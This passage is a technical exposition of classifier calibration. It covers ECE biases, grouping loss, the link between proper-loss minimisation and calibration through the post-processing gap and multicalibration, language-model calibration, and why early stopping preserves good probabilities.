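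Classwise calibration excludes that error but still permits others. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to mole, melanoma and keratosis in each of the six possible orders, equally often. When the classes in descending order of probability are mole, melanoma, keratosis, or a rotation of that sequence, the true frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the other three orders, they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Mole gets a probability of 0.6 in two orders, with true frequencies of 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The averages also match for every other class and value, so the network is classwise calibrated even though none of its six lists is correct.

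A jointly calibrated network can still have grouping loss, because photographs that all receive the predicted probabilities 70/20/10 can have different true class probabilities. The three-part decomposition also applies to top-label calibration if the outcome is whether the predicted label is correct. The grouping loss then measures how much the probability of being correct varies among inputs with the same confidence.

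Researchers mostly test the weakest version of calibration because the others need far more data. The standard ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, and hardly any two of them receive the same list of 1,000 probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that expected calibration error estimates only top-label calibration error. A low value therefore does not show whether the probabilities for the other 999 classes are calibrated.

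### How binning biases the expected calibration error

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ predictions, they compare the accuracy with the average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Pooling different confidences in one bin biases the measured calibration error downwards. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.68 and are right 58% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error, although every confidence is off by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, the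 binned version of a model has a lower calibration error than the model itself.

Limited data bias ECE upwards. In a bin of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated network will rarely be right exactly 70 times. Its accuracy will typically differ from its confidence by about 0.04, and because ECE averages absolute differences, these gaps don't cancel across bins. Using more bins reduces the downward bias from binning but leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which increases the upward bias. More data remove only the upward bias, so with a fixed set of bins ECE may not converge to the true calibration error.

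To see which bias dominates in practice, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, built test cases where the true calibration error is known. For each of 176 two-class classifiers trained on real tabular data, they fitted a model of how often the positive class occurs at each output. They then drew new labels from that model, so its frequencies were exactly true for those labels. Half of the classifiers had a true calibration error below about 0.012. Most estimators that, like ECE, fit frequencies and measure the gap on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the draws. Sampling noise thus usually outweighed the cancellation inside bins for well-calibrated classifiers and test sets of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

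The paper's own estimator, V-ECE, uses no bins. It fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the test data. For each prediction in the remaining fifth, it subtracts the output from the label and reverses the sign if the function would lower the output. The average of these differences estimates the calibration error. V-ECE uses only the direction of the function's correction, and a wrong direction can only reduce the expected result, so on average V-ECE gives a lower bound on the true error. With two classes, it typically recovered 84% of the true error, and an ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate. With more classes, it recovered about 72% and was clearly better than the alternatives. The benchmark covers only tabular data and takes its true frequencies from a fitted model, so they may be rougher than real ones.

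All these estimators use only outputs and labels, so they cannot detect a grouping loss, however precise they become. Detecting one requires the inputs as well.

### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on the posterior, which nobody observes. The method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues gets around this by taking inputs with the same output, splitting them into regions and measuring how often the class occurs in each region. If the output is 0.7 but the frequencies in two equally large regions are 0.6 and 0.8, the posterior must vary within the group, and the grouping loss under squared error is at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. In general,

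$$\text{grouping loss} = \text{variance between regions} + \text{average variance within regions}$$

We can measure only the variance between regions from the data, so this is a lower bound. How tight it is depends on how the group is split into regions. In the cancer group, the bound is the full 0.16 if the regions separate the two kinds of patient, 0.04 if the regions have frequencies of 0.4 and 0.8, and zero if the split is random.

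Observed class frequencies differ between small regions by chance even if the posterior is constant, so the method subtracts the variance expected from sampling. Binning also inflates the grouping loss, unlike the calibration loss, because a bin from 0.5 to 1 contains inputs with different outputs and therefore different posteriors. The method estimates this extra variance from a smooth calibration curve and subtracts it too.

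A decision tree fitted on half of the data splits the inputs into regions by their final features. The frequencies in each region are computed from the other half, so that chance patterns the tree has fitted don't bias them. In a simulation with a known posterior, the corrected bound was close to the true grouping loss when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

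### What trained networks show

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 27 image networks trained on ImageNet and available to the public. They tested them on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs and on two altered collections. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added blur, noise, snow and similar corruptions. They also tested BART, a language model, on deciding whether a question belongs to a given topic. It had trained on five of the ten topics. The table gives a selection, with top-label figures for the image networks:

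| Network | Test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) | Grouping loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet validation | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-C, snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet validation | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
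| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| BART | topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART | unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

On the ordinary validation photographs, no network had an estimated grouping loss above 0.003. The estimates were much larger on altered images, especially for the more accurate networks. On snowy photographs, ConvNeXt Large was almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration loss of 0.002, but its grouping loss was at least fifteen times as large. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss to 0.000 in every row of the table and left the grouping loss nearly unchanged, as the theory predicts.

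On ImageNet-R, the variation followed image style. Predictions with the same confidence were right more often than average for sketches and less often for embroidery, cartoons and tattoos. Applying a random mixture of corruptions instead of snow alone lowered the estimate for ConvNeXt Large from 0.030 to 0.016. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that errors from different corruptions partly cancel within a region.

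The low values on ordinary data are weaker evidence than the high values on altered data. A high lower bound proves that the outputs differ from the posterior, but a low one may mean only that the tree found no useful split. The tree uses the network's final features, so if the network has discarded the difference between two kinds of image, no split can recover it. Certifying a network as free of grouping loss would require a matching upper bound, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues do not have.

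*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) later looked for grouping loss in the language model Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues asked the model for people's years of birth and scored its confidence by how consistently it answered the same question. The scores were close to calibrated on average, but calibration varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the tree-based estimate of the grouping loss was only 0.002, against a calibration loss of 0.013. An average this small can hide a large error for a small group, and the tree may also have missed part of the variation. The scores measure agreement between answers and are not softmax outputs, so the results show how grouping loss can arise but do not test the claim about cross-entropy.

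In 2025, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether the estimates predict anything useful, using six pre-trained language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. They recalibrated each model, then measured how much its decisions improved with further training. An estimate based on the grouping loss accounted for about half of the variation in that improvement, while ECE and the other calibration errors accounted for at most a tenth. The improvement was usually larger than the estimate, as expected from a method that detects only part of the grouping loss.

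## Why a network that cannot represent the posterior may still be calibrated

A network's architecture limits the functions it can compute, and the posterior for a real problem is unlikely to be one of them. Many people still expect calibrated outputs because cross-entropy is a proper loss. According to the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, its logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly optimises cross-entropy. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to this expectation and a condition under which it is correct.

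### A logistic regression that is not calibrated

Logistic regression is about the simplest network for two classes. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a logit $t$, and turns $t$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the two-class form of softmax.

In the counterexample the input is a single number $x$ and the two classes are equally common. Class 0 is uniform on $[-3, 1]$ and class 1 is uniform on $[-1, 3]$, so each has density $\tfrac14$ on its own interval and zero elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

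$$P(\text{class 1} \mid x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for } -3 \le x < -1 \\ 0.5 & \text{for } -1 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{for } 1 < x \le 3 \end{cases}$$

Half of all inputs lie in the overlap, where the two classes are equally likely. Logistic regression can only output probabilities of the form $\sigma(wx + b)$. By symmetry the best $b$ is zero, and the expected cross-entropy is lowest at a slope $w$ of about 1.45.

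| $x$ | True posterior | Fitted output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The fitted curve rises steadily across the overlap, where the posterior is flat, and it is still well below 1 just past the overlap, where class 1 is certain. Of the inputs with an output of 0.79, only half belong to class 1. Each output value occurs at only one $x$, so inputs with different posteriors never share an output. The grouping loss is therefore zero, and the posterior error is all miscalibration.

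More data would not help, because the fitted curve already minimises the population loss. A slope of zero would give an output of 0.5 everywhere, which is calibrated, but its expected loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted curve. Minimising the loss therefore rules out a calibrated solution that the model can represent. At the minimum, the errors (label minus output) average zero over all inputs and are uncorrelated with $x$. These are only two constraints, one for each weight, whereas calibration requires the errors to average zero at every output value.

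### Calibration and post-processing

Replacing the fitted curve's outputs below 0.19 with 0, those above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 0.5 gives the exact posterior and lowers the expected loss from 0.424 to 0.347. A correction like this, which uses only the output, is called post-processing.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. The proof considers each output value separately. A post-processing function must replace every output of 0.7 with the same number. If 70% of the inputs with that output belong to class 1, no number has a lower expected loss than 0.7, because the loss is proper. If only 60% do, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss.

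Calibration is therefore a form of local optimality. No remapping of a calibrated network's outputs can lower its loss, though other predictors may be far better. The earlier cancer classifier meets this condition, although its output is wrong for every patient in the group.

Whether minimising the loss gives calibration then depends on whether the model family contains the post-processed versions of its models. A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves and outputs one number per leaf, so changing those numbers can apply any post-processing. A tree with the lowest population loss for its size is therefore calibrated, however crude it is. The logistic curve cannot take the shape of three flat steps, so it stays miscalibrated.

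### The post-processing gap and smooth calibration error

A neural network of moderate size can't represent every post-processing function, especially one with jumps, and nobody expects perfect calibration from it. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version that allows only gentle corrections. If a function $\kappa$ changes an output $v$ to $\kappa(v)$, the correction $\kappa(v) - v$ must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that when $v$ moves by 0.01 the correction moves by at most 0.01. The post-processing gap is the amount of expected squared loss that such functions can remove:

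$$\mathrm{pGap}(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))^2\big] - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \kappa(p(x)))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $p(x)$ is the output. To measure calibration they use the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(p) = \sup_{h}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))\, h(p(x))\big]$$

The function $h$ must be 1-Lipschitz and gives each output value a weight between −1 and 1. Without the Lipschitz condition, the best choice would be +1 wherever the outputs are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, which would give the expected calibration error computed without bins. With the condition, errors in opposite directions partly cancel if they occur at nearby output values.

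The main theorem holds for every predictor and every distribution with two classes:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(p)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(p) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(p)$$

For the left side, let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,h(p)]$ for any allowed $h$. Expanding the square shows that adding $\beta h(p)$ to the output changes the expected loss by $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(p)^2]$, which is at most $-\beta^2$ because $h$ never exceeds 1 in size. (If the new output falls outside $[0,1]$, moving it to the nearest end lowers the loss further.) So a miscalibration of $\beta$ allows an improvement of at least $\beta^2$. For the right side, a correction $h$ lowers the loss by $2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,h(p)] - \mathbb{E}[h(p)^2]$, which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

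Two examples show that the constants can't be improved. If a network outputs 0.6 for every toss of a fair coin, its smooth calibration error is 0.1 and its gap is 0.01, exactly the square of the error. Now suppose half of the inputs always belong to class 0 and get an output of 0.4, while the rest always belong to class 1 and get 0.6. The smooth calibration error is 0.04 and the gap is 0.07, just under the upper limit of 0.08. As the outputs in this second example move closer to one half, the ratio of gap to error approaches two.

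The second case also shows that smooth calibration error can be small when the outputs are badly wrong. Every output is wrong by 0.4, yet the smooth calibration error is 0.04, because moving both outputs by 0.1 to one half would make the network perfectly calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos et al., 2026) describes smooth calibration error as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated set of predictions. The logistic regression above has a smooth calibration error of only about 0.012, although its outputs differ from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average. Its outputs just below 0.81 are too high, those just above are too low, and the two errors largely cancel.

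Predictions with a small smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose every patient with a predicted risk of 0.49 has the disease and every patient with 0.51 does not, and the two groups are equally large. The smooth calibration error is about 0.005, but a doctor who treats whenever the risk exceeds one half is wrong every time. Gopalan and colleagues prove that such cases exist at any positive level of smooth calibration error. Under a suitable proper loss with values between −1 and 1, the predictions have an expected loss of 1, and post-processing brings it to 0. If predictions are perfectly calibrated, post-processing can't reduce their expected loss under any proper loss. Adding a little random noise to the predictions before acting on them restores a weaker guarantee, which compares them only with post-processed predictions that also have noise added.

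For cross-entropy the theorem needs a change. Suppose two equally common inputs have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the network outputs almost 0 and almost 1. The smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the cross-entropy that post-processing could remove grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues solve this by correcting the logit instead of the probability, with 1-Lipschitz corrections of at most 4. They define a matching smooth calibration error whose weights are functions of the logit and change at most a quarter as fast as it does. Marking the logit versions with a star, they prove

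$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}^*(p)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}^*(p) \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}^*(p), \qquad \mathrm{smCE}(p) \le \mathrm{smCE}^*(p)$$

If no such correction of the logits can lower a network's expected cross-entropy by more than 0.02, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. Temperature scaling gives a rough test on held-out data. It also corrects the logits, so if it lowers the held-out loss substantially, the network is not close to locally optimal.

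### Why deep networks might meet the condition

The theorem links two properties of a predictor, however it was produced. To explain why trained networks are often calibrated, we also need reasons to think that training leaves only a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues offer three, but only one includes a theorem about training.

That theorem concerns regularised minimisation, which minimises the loss plus a penalty $\lambda \mu(p)$, where $\mu$ measures the complexity of the predictor $p$, for example by its number of layers. Suppose the family also contains every gently post-processed version of each of its predictors, and post-processing adds at most 1 to $\mu$. If post-processing lowered the minimiser's squared loss by more than $\lambda$, it would also lower the total, because it raises the penalty by at most $\lambda$. This is impossible, since the minimiser already has the lowest total.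 Post-processing can therefore lower the loss by at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 0.1 for $\lambda = 0.01$. The proof does not require the family to contain the posterior.

The theorem may apply to ordinary training, but this is a conjecture. Many theorists suspect that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating weights on small batches of examples, behaves as if it minimised the loss plus some complexity penalty that nobody has yet identified. The theorem would apply if they are right and if post-processing raises that penalty only slightly.

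Another reason is that a few extra layers can make a gentle correction. If adding a layer and retraining would noticeably lower the test loss of a state-of-the-art network, its developers would probably have done so already. This argument depends on developers' habits and assumes that retraining would find the improvement. Błasiok and colleagues formalise the idea with an idealised algorithm that adds layers step by step, but developers do not train networks that way.

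They also suggest that stochastic gradient descent may easily update a deep enough network to post-process its own output. If so, it would have made the correction by the end of training. They call this "informal and speculative".

All three reasons concern the population loss, and the paper sets aside how this differs from the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues think this difference explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so they could be locally optimal for the training loss but far from locally optimal for the loss on new photographs.

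### Calibration within subgroups

Post-processing uses only the output, so a network can have a gap of zero and still be wrong in opposite directions for two kinds of patient. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, which computer scientists introduced as a standard of fairness. It asks for calibration within every subgroup from a large collection. In the formal version, an auditor is a function $c$ of the input and the output with values between −1 and 1, and a predictor is multicalibrated to within $\gamma$ if every auditor in a given class satisfies

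$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[c(x, p(x))\,(y - p(x))\big]\Big| \le \gamma$$

An auditor could equal 1 for patients over 60 whose output is near 0.3, and 0 for everyone else. Smooth calibration error is the special case in which the auditors are 1-Lipschitz functions of the output alone. If the auditors could be any functions of the input, the largest violation would equal the average distance between output and posterior. How closely multicalibration ties the output to the posterior therefore depends on which auditors it includes.

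Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) use all neural networks with $k$ nodes (single computing units) as auditors in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They prove that for every $\alpha > 0$, and for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, any $n$-node network whose expected squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$. This holds even if the network is far from the posterior, and the result extends to cross-entropy.

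The proof again uses a calibration error to lower the loss. If an auditor $c$ finds a violation of size $\beta$, adding $\beta c$ to the output lowers the expected squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. A network can include this correction by growing from $n$ to $n + k + 2$ nodes. So if the best $n$-node network has a violation of size $\beta$, the lowest achievable loss drops by at least $\beta^2$ between those two sizes. That loss never rises with size and always lies between 0 and 1, so only a limited number of large drops are possible.

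With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the guarantee can fail at no more than 10,200 network sizes, and at any other size the best network is multicalibrated to within 0.1. For the cancer classifier, an auditor that equals 1 for the half with a true risk of 1, and −1 for the half with a true risk of 0.2, gives a violation of 0.4, which exceeds this bound. The best network at those other sizes therefore could not make this error if 100 nodes are enough to tell the halves apart.

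The guarantee is much weaker for small groups, because a violation is the group's share of the population multiplied by its average error. A group with a share of 5% can never produce a violation above 0.05, even if every output for it is wrong. Limiting that group's average error to 0.1 requires $\gamma = 0.005$, which raises the number of network sizes at which the guarantee may fail to about four million. Penalising size avoids these exceptions. If the size and weights are chosen together to minimise the loss plus $\alpha n/(k+2)$, the resulting network is always multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$.

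Like the post-processing result, this one concerns the population loss and does not show that any training algorithm reaches the minimum. When the examples greatly outnumber the weights, standard bounds extend the guarantee to training data, but Błasiok and colleagues consider those bounds too loose to describe real networks. They suggest that the theorem may be more relevant to training that makes a single pass through the data, as is common for language models, because every example is then new to the network. They also warn against concluding that a low loss ensures fairness, partly because no auditor can protect a group that the input does not identify.

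### Guarantees for finite training sets

Two papers from 2025 relate calibration on the training data to calibration on the population. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, bound the difference between the smooth calibration error on the training set and on the population. The bound shrinks as the training set grows, and it is larger for models that can compute a wider range of functions. They apply it to several training methods, including gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer.

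The guarantee for those networks assumes that a clear margin separates the two classes in the training data after a transformation set by the network's starting weights. Under that assumption, the theorem guarantees both low calibration error and low classification error. But a classifier's error rate can be near zero only if the Bayes error is too, so almost every input must have an obvious class. The theorem therefore doesn't cover problems like the ambiguous lesion, where the posterior is far from 0 and 1. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that the separation assumption is strong. Their result for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, needs no margin, but it requires trees at least as deep as the number of input features, $d$. The bound is then useful only when there are far more than $2^d$ training examples, where $2^d$ is about a million for 20 features.

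Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace the abstract complexity penalty with a standard one, the squared size of the fitted function, weighted by $\lambda$. They prove that the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most $\sqrt{\lambda + e}$, where $e$ is how far training stopped short of the minimum. The bound for new data has additional terms. Their proof also assumes that the family contains post-processed versions of its functions. They checked this assumption for kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. It holds for the Laplace kernel when the input is a single number, but fails for the Laplace kernel with more than one input feature and for the Gaussian kernel in any dimension. A weaker guarantee still holds in those cases, with a bound that shrinks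 in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows.

In one experiment, an extremely large penalty brought the calibration error close to zero by making the network output the overall class frequency for every input.

### A test on language models

The two-class theory predicts that a network will be calibrated when it is trained with a proper loss and can easily correct its own confidence, and that it may not be otherwise. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to language models and tested this prediction in more than 650 evaluations.

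They asked each model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The share of the most common answer was the model's confidence. They then considered adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the whole group of most common answers by an amount that depends only on this confidence, and proved that the confidence is calibrated if and only if no such adjustment can reduce the model's loss. They assume, but do not prove, that pre-training brings a model close to this state. They argue that this should hold when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word.

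Models trained only with cross-entropy to predict the next word were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Among these, less accurate models were about as well calibrated as more accurate ones, and some with under a billion weights were well calibrated. One would expect this if calibration does not depend on being close to the posterior. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family built from the same starting model, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy stayed better calibrated than one that then went through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a loss that is not proper.

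Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on mathematics problems, even in models trained only with cross-entropy. On school-level problems the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 answers was well below 100%, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues expected poor calibration here because a model that must reason its way to an answer cannot predict that answer in advance. To test this explanation, they trained a small add-on for each of five models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the distribution more accurately, the original model was better calibrated.

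## Training a large network to convergence on a limited sample

The theorems on calibration and on the posterior concern the population loss, but developers can only minimise the training loss. If a network has enough weights to fit every training label, no finite setting of the weights minimises that loss. The longer training continues, the closer the outputs move to 0 and 1, even where the posterior is far from both.

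### Why the weights grow without limit

In two-class logistic regression, with the labels now written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the cross-entropy on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$, where $w \cdot x$ is the logit for the input $x$. A training set is separable if some $w$ gives every example a logit whose sign matches its label. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, the equations $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ have a solution for any list of labels, so the training set is separable even when the labels are noisy.

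Doubling such a $w$ doubles every $y_i\,w \cdot x_i$ and so lowers the loss on every example. With repeated doubling, the training loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite $w$ minimizes the loss.

The population loss behaves differently. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.7 and appears once in the training set, with the label "class 1". If its logit is $c$, the expected loss on new examples of the same kind is

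$$0.7 \log(1 + e^{-c}) + 0.3 \log(1 + e^{c}) = \log(1 + e^{-c}) + 0.3c$$

| Logit $c$ | Output for class 1 | Loss on the training example | Expected loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3.00 |

The expected loss is lowest at $c = 0.847$, where the output equals the posterior. At $c = 2$ it exceeds 0.693, the loss of a network that outputs 0.5 for every input, and for larger $c$ it rises by about 0.3 per unit of logit. The predicted class is the same in every row, so the error rate stays at 30%. If the single training label had been "class 0", training would have pushed the logit toward negative values. At $c = -5$ the expected loss is 3.51, and the network also predicts the less likely class.

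Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how the weights grow. After $t$ steps of gradient descent,

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one that satisfies $y_i\,\hat{w} \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every example. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

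This happens because the gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as its logit grows, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. Each step then adds a combination of support vectors to the weights, and the maximum-margin vector is also a combination of them.

The logit of a support vector grows like $\log t$, so raising it from 5 to 10 takes about $e^5$, or 148, times as many steps. Training never reaches the limit, and "trained to convergence" means in practice that training stopped when the training loss was tiny. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the weight vector in this late phase mostly gets longer while its direction changes slowly.

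Soudry and colleagues proved the same behaviour for cross-entropy with several classes. In their experiments, momentum did not change the direction, but the optimiser Adam led to a different one. Weight growth does not depend on the optimiser, because on separable data the training loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit.

### Fewer errors and worse probabilities

The maximum-margin classifier fits all the training data but usually gets some new inputs wrong. As the weights grow, the loss on each of those inputs grows in proportion to $\log t$. The population loss therefore rises without limit, even while the error rate improves. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

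| Epoch | Size of the weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They comment that the rising validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse", and they advise developers to use the validation error to decide when to stop training. This is sound advice for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but the model's probabilities did get worse. Since the irreducible loss is fixed, the rise in validation loss from 0.52 to 1.18 means the average KL divergence from the posterior to the output grew by about 0.66.

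The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training the last layer on top of fixed features. The CIFAR-10 network follows the predicted pattern, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Early stopping when the model can represent the posterior

A network that ends up far from the posterior may have been close to it earlier in training. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, using a setting where the other conditions hold. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and the labels come from a logistic model with true weights $w^*$, so the model can represent the posterior. The paper focuses mainly on problems with at least as many feature directions as examples, which makes the training set separable, and with labels noisy enough that the Bayes error stays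 above a constant.

One simulation used 2,000 features and 1,000 examples. Feature $i$ had variance $1/i^2$, and the true weights were 1 for the first 100 features and 0 for the rest. The true logit therefore had a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the posterior was between 0.22 and 0.78 for roughly two thirds of inputs. When gradient descent was stopped at a suitable point, both the population loss and the classification error were close to the lowest possible. Both rose as it continued until it fit every label.

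Their first theorem says when to stop. Let $w^*_k$ be the true weights restricted to the $k$ directions that contribute most to the logit. If training stops when the training loss first falls to that of $w^*_k$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\; \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_k\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; V_k$$

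Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the features, and $V_k$ is the variance of the part of the true logit that $w^*_k$ leaves out. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero, and so does the excess loss, for every problem of this kind and any number of features.

The inequalities between losses derived earlier imply that the posterior error also vanishes. Wu and colleagues, like Ji and colleagues, call it "calibration error", but their result is stronger than calibration in the usual sense.

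The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any reference weights $u$, where $\hat{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is a small enough step size:

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat{L}(w_t) \;\le\; \hat{L}(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

As long as the training loss is above $\hat{L}(u)$, the distance from $w_t$ to the reference $u$ can't exceed the length of $u$, so $w_t$ is at most twice as long as $u$. Gradient descent therefore matches the training loss of $u$ while its weights are still small. With enough examples, the training loss is close to the population loss for all small weight vectors at once, so if training stops at that point, the weights do nearly as well as $u$ on new data.

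Nobody could apply this stopping rule, because it requires the training loss of the true weights, which are unknown. Wu and colleagues interpret the theorem as a guarantee for gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time. The theorem shows that the model reaches good probabilities at some point during training, but a developer would still have to find that point, for example by monitoring the loss on held-out data.

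### What happens without early stopping

For the same problems, Wu and colleagues prove that the population loss tends to infinity if gradient descent continues indefinitely. The posterior error stays above $e^{-C s}$ however large the sample is, where $C$ is a constant and $s$ is the standard deviation of the true logit.

This is because the output tends to 0 or 1 for almost every input when the weights grow without limit in a fixed direction. Where the true probability is 0.7, the squared error tends to 0.09 if the output tends to 1 and 0.49 if it tends to 0. The theorem holds for any direction, so even weights pointing exactly along $w^*$, which would make the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, would give the wrong probabilities.

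Dividing all the logits by a temperature can undo the growth in the weights' length, but it doesn't change their direction, which may also be poor. Wu and colleagues showed this using classification error, which does not depend on the weights' length. They considered problems with $n$ training examples and on the order of $n \ln n$ feature directions, relatively few of which affect the label. With high probability, every weight vector that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires quadrupling $\ln n$, for example by going from a thousand examples to a trillion.

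Early stopping needs far fewer examples than training to convergence. If the excess loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the first theorem guarantees under suitable conditions, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many examples. The comparison applies to problems whose number of features grows with the sample size. With a fixed, finite number of features, a large enough noisy sample is no longer separable.

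These results assume a logistic posterior. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, found a similar advantage without that assumption. In their model, each class has a Gaussian distribution and a random fraction of the labels is flipped. With 10% flipped, the true posterior always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but the output of logistic regression approaches 0 or 1 far from the decision boundary.

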